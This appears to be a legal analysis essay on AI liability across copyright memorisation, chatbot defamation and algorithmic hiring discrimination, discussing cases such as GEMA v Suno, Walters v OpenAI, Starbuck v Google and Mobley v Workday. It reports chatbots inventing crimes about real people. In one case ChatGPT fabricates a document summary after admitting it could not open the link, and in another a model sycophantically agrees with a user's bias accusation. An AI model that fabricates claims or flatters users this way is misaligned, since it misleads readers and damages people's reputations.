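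Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises the court for treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as an infringement, and for relying on short fragments as proof. He also cites an estimate that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give a model with 70 billion parameters room for roughly 30 gigabytes. That is a tiny fraction of a large model's training data, so the model must have lost most of what it was trained on. But GEMA only needed to show that particular songs had survived, and the estimate doesn't rule that out, since 30 gigabytes could hold the plain text of about 50,000 novels.

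Lemley and Cooper think that under current law, American courts will most likely take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. (Lemley discloses that he formerly represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits.) The functional test would replace a yes-or-no question about storage with a question about the model's disposition, namely how readily it outputs the work. Someone would have to decide how easy extraction must be for the model to count as containing a copy.

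Some German scholars would similarly limit reproduction to works that a person can make perceptible "with reasonable effort", according to Verfassungsblog. The Munich court kept the broad legal definition but got much the same effect by stressing how simple the prompts were. The difference will matter when a claimant uses a very complicated prompt to extract a work. Under the court's definition, the model still contains the work if the prompt didn't supply it, so a company could be liable for a copy that almost no one could reach.

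### Six melodies and up to 176 tries

*GEMA v Suno*, which the same Munich chamber decided on 31 July 2026, came closer to testing this because some of the songs took many attempts to produce. GEMA entered the lyrics, the title and a style, and Suno's model generated the melody, harmony and rhythm. GEMA ran each prompt unchanged between 4 and 176 times. The claim covered only the music, which the lyrics in the prompts did not reveal.

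The court found infringement at four points:

- Suno copied the songs in the United States to train its models.
- The models, on servers in Germany, contained reproductions of the songs.
- Suno offered the public a service that held the songs ready for retrieval.
- The service produced recognisable versions of them.

Suno said that GEMA had provoked the matches. The judges replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer a model, because the input, the parameters and the probabilities stay the same. They were right, since drawing 176 times from the same distribution reveals what it contains without changing it. Repetition does make a chance match more likely, but chance is a poor explanation for a whole melody, because the same lyrics could fit countless tunes. Having ruled out chance and steering, the judges held that one matching output per song was enough to prove memorisation.

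Suno also argued that its model's parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA had never claimed they held all of it, and that models tend to retain works that appear often in the training data, as hits such as "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young" probably do.

The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files. A progressively stored JPEG scatters the information about any one part of the image through the file. An MP3 permanently discards detail and keeps mainly what people can hear. Both still count as copies, so scattered or lost information does not prevent a model's weights from counting as copies too. The chamber had described OpenAI's models as taking over the lyrics completely, but it relaxed that requirement for Suno, and the test now depends on which parts of the work survive rather than how much of it.

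The comparison works well against those two objections, but it is less convincing on reliability. An MP3 player plays the same song every time, while Suno's model might need 176 tries. Suno argued that a reproduction has to be stable and repeatable. The judges answered that anyone with full access to the parameters could repeat the result, and that the law doesn't require repeatability anyway. The first answer is technically right, because software given the same weights, prompt and random numbers should produce the same song again. But ordinary users of Suno don't have that control.

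GEMA lost one argument because of the number of tries. German law gives authors a specific right over making works available to people at a time those people choose, and the judges held that a user who may have to try 176 times can't choose the time. GEMA won instead on a broader right of communication to the public, which required only that the songs could reach a public at all, even at one match in 176 tries. Suno had 2.2 million visitors in a single month of 2024. If 10,000 people each entered such a prompt once, about 57 would get the famous tune at that rate. The rate is a very rough estimate, and the true one could easily be several times higher or lower.

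As in the OpenAI case, the court held the provider responsible rather than the user, because the prompts left the musical choices to the model. Suno can appeal the ruling. Conventus Law notes that the reasoning doesn't extend to a provider whose model infringes only when users steer it towards a particular work. Future defendants will presumably argue that the prompts in their cases steered the model in this way.

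### Weights that never held a picture

The English case does not directly contradict the Munich one, because Getty Images, a picture agency, made a different argument. It sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Getty at first also claimed that Stability had infringed by training the model and by generating certain images. It dropped those claims during the trial, partly because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

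The remaining copyright claim concerned importing and distributing the model. British law forbids importing or dealing in an article that one knows or has reason to believe is an "infringing copy", and an article can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because training them involved copying its pictures, wherever that happened. It did not argue that the weights stored the pictures.

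In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloadable model could in principle be an infringing copy. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never had. Using copies to train the model did not make the model itself a copy, just as a painter's work doesn't infringe merely because the painter learned from pirated art books.

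The two courts decided different questions on different evidence. GEMA presented outputs that matched particular songs and argued that the model had retained those songs. Getty's final argument would have applied to any model trained on unlicensed pictures, whether or not it could reproduce any of them. The ruling against Getty doesn't settle whether an English claimant would win with good evidence that a model had memorised a particular photograph.

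Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported. The appeal can't settle whether training or generating images infringes copyright in Britain, because Getty dropped those claims at trial. The High Court's decision on the model's weights stands until the Court of Appeal rules.

### One summary, or answers that systematically copy

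The Court of Justice of the European Union, which could override the Munich rulings in part, is considering its first generative AI case. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers from its chatbot Gemini. The claim relies on the right EU law gives press publishers over online use of their articles, not on copyright, but the two raise similar problems. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges had begun to deliberate, but no judgment had appeared by early December.

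Like Company's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The article mentioned no pool, and one of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. An answer can be badly wrong without infringing, and Szpunar thought this one probably didn't infringe.

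The CJEU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out the Advocate General's test for whether using an article is a reproduction. It depends on whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, and on whether the answer relates facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The second part is the traditional comparison of an output with a work, plus the question of whether the reader still needs the original.

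Szpunar applies a different standard to the publisher's right over making articles available to the public. A chatbot generally infringes that right when an article's expression is *systematically* recognisable in answers to users' questions about it. One copied answer would not show that, so a publisher would need to put many questions to the chatbot and report how many answers copied the article. Under his rule on responsibility, the provider is liable if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it. Judging this also requires evidence beyond a single answer, about the deployed system and its filters.

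The case may not settle whether a trained model is itself a copy. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses "the trained model in itself" in a separate passage, but within a part on training that he calls hypothetical. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he advises the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible. He also warns that some of his views on these matters are provisional. If the judges follow him, they will rule on Gemini's answers but not on whether the model itself is a copy.

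At the hearing, Szpunar raised the possibility of treating training and output as one chain of events to decide where the damage occurred. Guadamuz (2026) objected strongly in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, arguing that training and answering are different acts. They may take place in different countries and involve different rights, and one can be lawful where the other is not. Szpunar compared the situation to printing a book without permission in one country and selling it in another. Guadamuz thinks it is more like someone reading a book in one country and reciting or summarising it in another.

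He is right that many answers don't depend on training data. Gemini can search the web and summarise an article it has just retrieved, so a copied paragraph in such an answer isn't evidence that the weights contain a copy. But he also says that a model "does not contain any copies as such". That is the point in dispute, and the Harry Potter results are evidence against it for at least some works. His comparison with a reader reciting from memory is also weak, because companies can duplicate a set of weights exactly and sell access to it. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a longer study of the case, lists Google as its funder, which is relevant but doesn't make the argument wrong. Szpunar's opinion deals with training and answers in separate parts.

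Guadamuz worried that courts would find copying in an output because of what happened in training. The Munich court reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring from outputs that plainly copied the songs that the model's weights contained copies. This approach protects a company whose model never reproduces anything, but it leaves a claimant who can't obtain a matching output with no way to prove that the model holds a copy.

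### The American cases without copied outputs

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without permission. In both cases the authors had no infringing outputs to show.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup took for granted that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books. But Anthropic had put filters between its models and the public, and the authors did not allege that any user had received an infringing copy. If users had seen such outputs, Alsup wrote, the "Authors would have a different case". So a judge could assume that the books were in the weights and still rule for the company on training, because nothing got out. (He did not extend this to the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library.)

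In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the evidence was that Meta's Llama models would not produce more than 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to make them recite. Lemley and Cooper note that Judge Vince Chhabria also stressed how little evidence the plaintiffs had offered of harm to the market for their books. The study by Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues suggests that the choice of plaintiff made a difference, and that J. K. Rowling would have had much better evidence against Meta. They could extract only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, from the same Llama model that had memorised 42% of a Harry Potter book.

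When the Munich judges applied American law to Suno's training in the United States, they rejected fair use. They distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's training material had reappeared in its outputs. They did not decide whether the weights are copies under American law, and no American court has decided that either.

### Copies that no user sees

Suppose a model has memorised a poem so weakly that it would recite the poem only once in a trillion requests. If the weights count as a copy, the company infringes from the day it installs them on a server, even though probably no reader will ever see the poem and the poet won't lose a sale. A court that looked only at outputs would never have to consider this poem. Verfassungsblog objects to the Munich reasoning because a latent representation arguably doesn't affect the rightsholder's economic interests until somebody perceives the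 work.

If the probability were higher and the model had enough users, though, the poem would reach some readers. An output-based claim requires the claimant to find an output, but the poet might never find one because copyright owners can't search other people's private chats.

A filter creates the reverse problem. Suppose a model would recite a song 60% of the time, but a filter catches the lyrics every time. Users never see the lyrics, so there is no output to compare with the song, even though the model is still disposed to recite it. The songwriter is safe only until the company removes the filter or publishes the weights. Lemley and Cooper's test doesn't by itself decide this case, because extracting the song is easy for an engineer at the company but nearly impossible for a customer.

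Courts could handle both problems better if they knew how likely a model was to produce a given work. GEMA had to enter prompts up to 176 times because it had access only to Suno's public service. An expert with the model's weights could calculate the probability of a given song directly, with and without the filter. Judges could then see whether a case was like the trillion-to-one poem or the filtered song.

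## Defamation: one false statement and the model's rate of error

Defamation law protects reputations against false statements, so a claim starts from one particular statement. In the United States, the claimant generally has to prove four things.

| What the claimant must prove | What it concerns |
| --- | --- |
| A false and damaging statement of fact about the claimant | The output, as a reader would understand it |
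| Publication, meaning that the statement reached somebody else | The output and who received it |
| Fault | What the maker did and knew |
| Harm | The effects of the output |

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to show negligence, that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, even if the publisher bore no ill will.

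In a defamation case about one sentence, a model's dispositions become relevant when the court considers fault. A newspaper editor can read a story before printing it, and a court can ask what the editor knew about that story. Nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. The company therefore has to take care in advance, with the model and the system as a whole, and it knows mostly how often they make errors.

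### What ChatGPT told Frederick Riehl

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. When he then gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT answered that it couldn't open links, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary anyway. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts, the summary described embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it identified as Mark Walters, a radio host. Walters had never held that post, and the complaint didn't mention him.

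Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. Within about an hour and a half he knew that the accusation was false, and according to the ABA Journal he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason at first let the case proceed without explaining her decision in detail, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported. On 19 May 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Her three independent grounds were meaning, fault and damages.

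Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts" about Walters. OpenAI warns every user in its terms and notices that ChatGPT can be wrong. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the foundation sued. Riehl knew from experience that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses" (order quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

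The messages about the link and the cutoff date were good reasons to distrust this summary, because they meant that ChatGPT couldn't have read the document. The general notice is a much weaker reason, because it applies equally to every answer, true or false. Goldman points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing these lawsuits. Someone who asked ChatGPT about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian it called a murderer, would have had little more than the general notice to warn them, and the answer also included correct details about his children.

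According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI suggested an even broader defence, that its outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really count as statements of fact. But how the software picks its words doesn't change what they mean to a reader, who sees a sentence saying that a man embezzled money.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will remain as effective as people come to trust AI more. A sensible reader checks what a chatbot says if it is wrong about people one time in three, but most readers won't check if it is wrong one time in 10,000, and it would be hard to call them unreasonable. So when a company improves its model, it becomes easier to argue that the company was careful but harder to argue that nobody would believe a false answer.

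On damages, the court ruled against Walters because he had admitted under questioning that the answer hadn't harmed him and that he wasn't seeking compensation for any loss. He also hadn't asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages.

### Care over every answer, knowledge of one

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistaken answer no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered nothing to rebut this. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes Cason's finding, based on OpenAI's work to reduce errors and its warnings,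 that the company "exercised reasonable care in designing and releasing ChatGPT".

In this way, OpenAI's work on all of ChatGPT's answers helped it win a case about one of them. But the findings that Goldman and Bar and Bench quote concern OpenAI's efforts, not how often ChatGPT accused innocent people. A company can try harder than all its competitors and still release a model that accuses innocent people too often. Goldman adds that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so OpenAI will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may not.

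Cason was right that knowing a product makes mistakes isn't negligence in itself, since every newspaper knows it will print some errors. A better-prepared claimant could have asked whether a simple change would have prevented this one. ChatGPT correctly told Riehl at first that it couldn't open the link, but it went wrong when he kept asking. An expert could rerun that conversation to measure how often the model invents a summary, and whether a different instruction or more training would have prevented it. If a simple fix would have cut the rate from, say, 40% to 1%, and OpenAI had known about it but not used it, a court could find negligence without making OpenAI liable for every error.

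Cason also held that Walters was a public figure on gun rights, so Walters had to prove actual malice. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) stresses the difference between knowing that ChatGPT might make a mistake and knowing that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably wrong.

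This makes it very hard for public figures to win. A company that multiplies its model's error rate by its number of conversations may be almost certain that the model will defame somebody this year. But it doesn't know whom, so on Cason's reasoning it doesn't act with actual malice towards any particular person. A public figure needs evidence that the company knew more than that, most obviously by telling the company about the false statement and seeing whether the model keeps making it.

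### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, alleges that he repeatedly complained to Google about false statements its AI made about him (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). He says he found in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagged Google and its chief executive, and asked for a correction. An employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer Gemini. Starbuck complained on X again that month, and in July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department.

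He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a conviction for assault, and that he had shot a man in the leg. According to four of the 22, he was involved in the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Google doesn't claim that any of the 22 statements is true.

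On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge takes the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so she made no finding about what Google did. She also left open whether an AI output can be defamatory, which Google had accepted for the purposes of its motion. She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had evidence of the warnings Riehl saw, while the Delaware court didn't yet know what warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require the recipient of an accusation to believe it.

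The letters may be Starbuck's best evidence of fault. If they listed the claim about the Capitol riot, and the people responsible for Google's models read them and did nothing, Google would have known that that particular statement was false while its software kept making it. Neither side has shown the court the letters, but Adams held that they could have listed the same false claims and that this possibility was enough for now. Starbuck will eventually have to prove what the individuals responsible for the outputs knew, because a public figure can't prove actual malice against a company in the abstract.

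The shooting is a harder case. It first appears in his list in October, and if no chatbot had mentioned it before then, no letter in August could have warned Google about it. Google would have known only that its models kept inventing crimes when people asked about Starbuck. That is knowledge of a disposition, though a much narrower one than chatbots' general tendency to make things up. Read strictly, Cason's test wouldn't count this knowledge, but there is a good argument that it should count as recklessness. A newspaper that had printed twenty false stories about the same man from the same source could hardly say it had no reason to doubt the twenty-first. Similarly, the traditional rule about dogs requires the owner to know that the dog is dangerous, but not whom it will bite next.

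Adams also allowed Starbuck to rely on his complaints about Bard, because Google had combined it with Gemini and the two might "share a defamatory design". This is possible, but a company can replace a model's weights without changing the product's name, or the reverse. If Google has kept the old versions, experts could ask each one about Starbuck to see whether the tendency carried over.

### A chatbot's confession

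Starbuck also relies on outputs from Google's AI about itself. These allegedly stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. The number of users would help prove publication, and the bias would help prove malice.

Google objected that Starbuck was accusing its AI of constantly lying about him while asking the court to believe the AI. Adams replied that she couldn't assume at this stage that the AI never told the truth. She said it was at least possible that the software kept track of its users, could examine its own programming, and had reported both accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but left it for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, also uses that word for this way of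 proving actual malice.

Adams's ruling is reasonable for a motion to dismiss, but the confession is very weak evidence. A model's weights and the text it is given wouldn't normally include a count of other people's conversations, unless Google had connected the model to its records. The number's exactness doesn't make it more believable, because a model that can invent a criminal conviction can also invent a seven-digit figure.

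Models also tend to go along with what a user suggests. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying, when Starbuck sued, that a sufficiently creative user can get a chatbot to say something misleading. Experts could test whether this happened here by having activists from the left and the right accuse the same model of bias against them and counting how often it agrees. If it agrees with all of them, its confession to Starbuck is not evidence that it was biased against him.

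Both claims could be investigated in better ways. Google's records may show who received which statements. To look for bias, experts could ask the models about Starbuck and fifty comparable activists, and compare how often the models invent crimes for each. A much higher rate for conservatives than for the others would suggest that something in the training or the data makes the models treat them differently. Showing that anyone intended this would also take evidence from the people who built the models, such as their emails.

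The lawsuit has not reached that stage. A Taiwanese review of five disputes, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), found that the case was still pending in mid-November 2026, and found no report of an appeal in *Walters*. No court had ordered an AI company to pay damages in any of the five. Starbuck's earlier lawsuit against Meta over its chatbot ended in a settlement that made him an adviser to the company.

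### An answer in Google's own words

A German court needed fewer steps to find Google liable. LG München I (2026), the regional court that also decided the GEMA cases, ruled on 28 May 2026 in a case about two connected publishing companies in Munich. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam". Users who did so saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from web pages, above the results. It began with "Yes" and said that the company was known for dubious business practices. The AI had mixed in information about unrelated firms. One of its main sources, a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publishers.

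German law lets a court order someone to stop an unlawful interference with another's rights without finding fault, so the judges didn't ask how careful Google had been. The main dispute was over whose statement the overview was. Google argued that it was only showing other people's information and that, like a search engine, it had to act only when somebody told it about an obvious violation. The judges found that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, gave readers advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They added that the publishers couldn't have sued the websites, which had never published these claims.

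Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that a publisher is responsible for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. Many people read only the front page of a newspaper, and the law protects the subject of a misleading headline from the false impression it gives those readers. Nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable. The judges also noted that the feature would be much less useful than Google said if everyone had to check every link.

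This reasoning is very different from Cason's. She asked how Riehl, an experienced user who had seen several warnings, would have understood the answer, while the Munich judges had in mind a hurried reader who sees a finished answer and moves on. Some of the difference comes from the facts, since ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't read the document. The remedies also differ, since Walters was suing for damages, while the publishers wanted an order telling Google to stop. Such an order is easier to justify against a careful company, because the company has to pay only if it repeats the statement. German law generally does require fault for damages.

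The model's disposition still mattered in Munich, because a court can order someone to stop only if there is a risk of repetition. Google showed that its overviews had changed, and that newer ones warned readers not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company. The judges found that the risk remained, because overviews vary from one search to the next and the algorithms might bring the old claims back. A series of tests without false claims would not have ruled that out. Google could have removed the risk by promising to pay a penalty for any repetition, but it hadn't.

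The court threatened Google with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected two of the publishers' complaints, one of them because the sentence they objected to didn't appear in either overview. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability highly unusual. According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Google said that it would appeal and that the "vast majority" of its overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but it concerns the overall rate of error, and the publishers were complaining about two particular overviews.

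In an American court, Google might try to rely on Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's content. Peter Henderson argues in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that a company has a stronger claim to this protection if its system pieces together third-party text, and a weaker one the more the company shapes what the model says. This could discourage companies from making their models safer. On this view, Section 230 would also give Google little help with an overview that made claims found on none of the pages it cited. Google didn't raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case.

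### Notice, and what blocking changes

*Large Libel Models*, an article by law professor Eugene Volokh, proposes a middle course called notice-and-block. A person who finds that a chatbot is making a false accusation tells the company, which then has to take reasonable steps to stop its software from repeating it. If the company doesn't, it can no longer say that it didn't know, so even a public figure may be able to prove actual malice.

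This avoids the problem Cason saw in Walters's argument, because a company can keep operating a model that sometimes makes mistakes. It also gives the company knowledge of a specific statement, which she found missing. The Munich judges similarly thought that Google's duty to check an overview might begin only after someone complained. But the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources.

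A company can compare a summary of web pages with the pages themselves. When a chatbot answers from its weights, there may be no source to compare the answer with, so the company has to decide whether to believe the person complaining. Someone with a real fraud conviction could also send a notice, and a company that fears a lawsuit may find it easiest to block everything.

Blocking is also hard to do precisely. A model can express the same accusation in many ways, so a filter for one sentence will miss most of them, while a filter for the person's name removes true information as well. In 2023 ChatGPT told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had actually exposed. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct this, but he later decided not to sue, mainly because of the cost. According to 報新聞, by February 2024 a newer version of ChatGPT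 described him differently, while the older one gave an error message when asked about him. The error message stopped the false story, but it also kept users from learning that Hood was the whistleblower. If the filter looked only for his name, it would have affected every other Brian Hood too.

A filter like this leaves the model's weights unchanged, so another product that uses them without the filter can still show people the accusation. A reliable block on every product may be enough for the person named, but it doesn't help anyone else. Suppose a model would generate false accusations against 10,000 different people if users asked about them, and 50 of those people find out and complain. If the company blocks those 50 names, the model will still generate false accusations against the other 9,950. Reducing that number requires changing how the model answers questions about people in general,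 for example by training it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks information about someone.

### The people who never find out

A company could make that change and bring its error rate close to zero without helping someone whose reputation it has already damaged. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google because an AI Overview allegedly said that the state's attorney general was suing it. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. If it is right about the cause, proof that 99.99% of overviews are accurate wouldn't bring back the customers it lost.

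But Wolf River knows what the overview said. Many victims won't know what a chatbot said about them, because it answers in private and may answer the next person differently. Tedone notes that this makes it hard to establish how many people saw a statement. That could be a particular obstacle in England, where a claimant has to show serious harm to reputation. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant, reads a false claim that she once set fire to a flat, and rents to someone else. Because she never hears about the claim, she can't send a notice or sue, and she won't appear in any count of complaints.

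Lawsuits are therefore a poor guide to how often models make false accusations. Walters found out unusually easily, because the answer went to a board member of an organisation he worked with. Starbuck is a well-known activist with a large audience and lawyers. Private people without an audience or lawyers are the least likely to discover a false accusation, and possibly the most likely to suffer from one, since a reader may find no other information about them to weigh against it.

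Testers could estimate the rate of false accusations by asking a model about several thousand ordinary people who have agreed to take part, but this wouldn't help the woman who lost the flat. The company could find her only by searching its users' conversations for answers that accuse private people of crimes.

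## Hiring discrimination: a wrong that shows only across many decisions

A rejection email usually doesn't tell a job applicant why she was rejected. It would read the same whether the employer found a better candidate or screened her out because of her age. A chatbot's false accusation is wrong whatever the chatbot tells other people, but a rejection often looks wrong only when compared with the employer's other decisions. Discrimination law therefore lets claimants use those decisions as evidence.

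American law has two main kinds of discrimination claim. In a disparate treatment claim, an applicant argues that the employer intentionally treated him worse because of his race, sex, age or another protected trait. In a disparate impact claim, he argues that a seemingly neutral practice, such as a test, disadvantages his group, whatever the employer intended. He has to identify the practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business.

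One decision can be enough to show disparate treatment, for instance if a manager writes that he wants somebody younger, but it isn't enough to show disparate impact. In a case against Uber, a judge wrote that the court "cannot draw an inference of disparity from a single data point".

### Sixty passes against forty

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal laws against employment discrimination, uses a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. It divides a group's pass rate by the highest group's pass rate, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a test, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67, which suggests the test has an adverse impact on women.

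The gap also has to be too large to put down to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate for both groups combined. If the employer treated both groups alike, z would be at least 1.96 or at most −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

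| Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,500 of 10,000 | 0.92 | 7.15 |

With ten applicants in each group, the ratio is the same but the evidence is very weak. If the employer tossed a coin for every application, the two groups would differ by at least two passes about half the time. One more woman passing would raise the ratio to 0.83. At these pass rates, z reaches 1.96 only with about 50 applicants in each group.

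In the last row, by contrast, the gap is almost certainly real, and 500 more women would have passed if their pass rate had matched the men's, but the ratio is well above 0.8. More data can show whether a disparity exists, but not how large a disparity the law should tolerate.

### Which decisions to count together

The ratio also depends on which decisions are counted. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, gave the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The model passes 70% of Black and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants for finance jobs. Both groups pass 55% of the time overall, but the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.67.

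Bommasani and colleagues found something similar in about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions. The company pymetrics had scored all the applicants on how they played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. Overall, its models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 showed adverse impact against them, and those 82 received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants.

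Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some bad ratios by chance. The researchers corrected for this, which reduced the count from 136 positions to 82, so chance is a poor explanation for the rest. They did not measure whether the games predict performance at work, so we can't tell from their results whether an employer could have justified the disparities. Most applicants also had not stated their race, and the researchers think they missed some adverse impact as a result.

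### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was doing for the same company as a contractor.

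Workday argued that it only sells software and doesn't hire anyone for its customers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that customers delegated to Workday the task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A company that sells a spreadsheet isn't an agent in this sense, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

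Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but the case law distinguishes knowing about an effect from intending it. Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed and compared Mobley's record to that of a hundred qualified applicants like him who are all rejected by one employer.

Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, only about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But Mobley's applications were not independent, because they all described the same man. A weak résumé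 or a habit of applying for very competitive jobs could also produce 100 rejections. His record was a good reason to let the case continue, but proving a disparity requires data about other applicants.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed collectively in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The group is people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The certification was preliminary and meant only that these people would be notified and could join. Workday objected that they had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. Lin answered that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which doesn't depend on whether a person would have got the job. Qualifications could still matter for damages.

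More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Lin also let claims under California law proceed, and in September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

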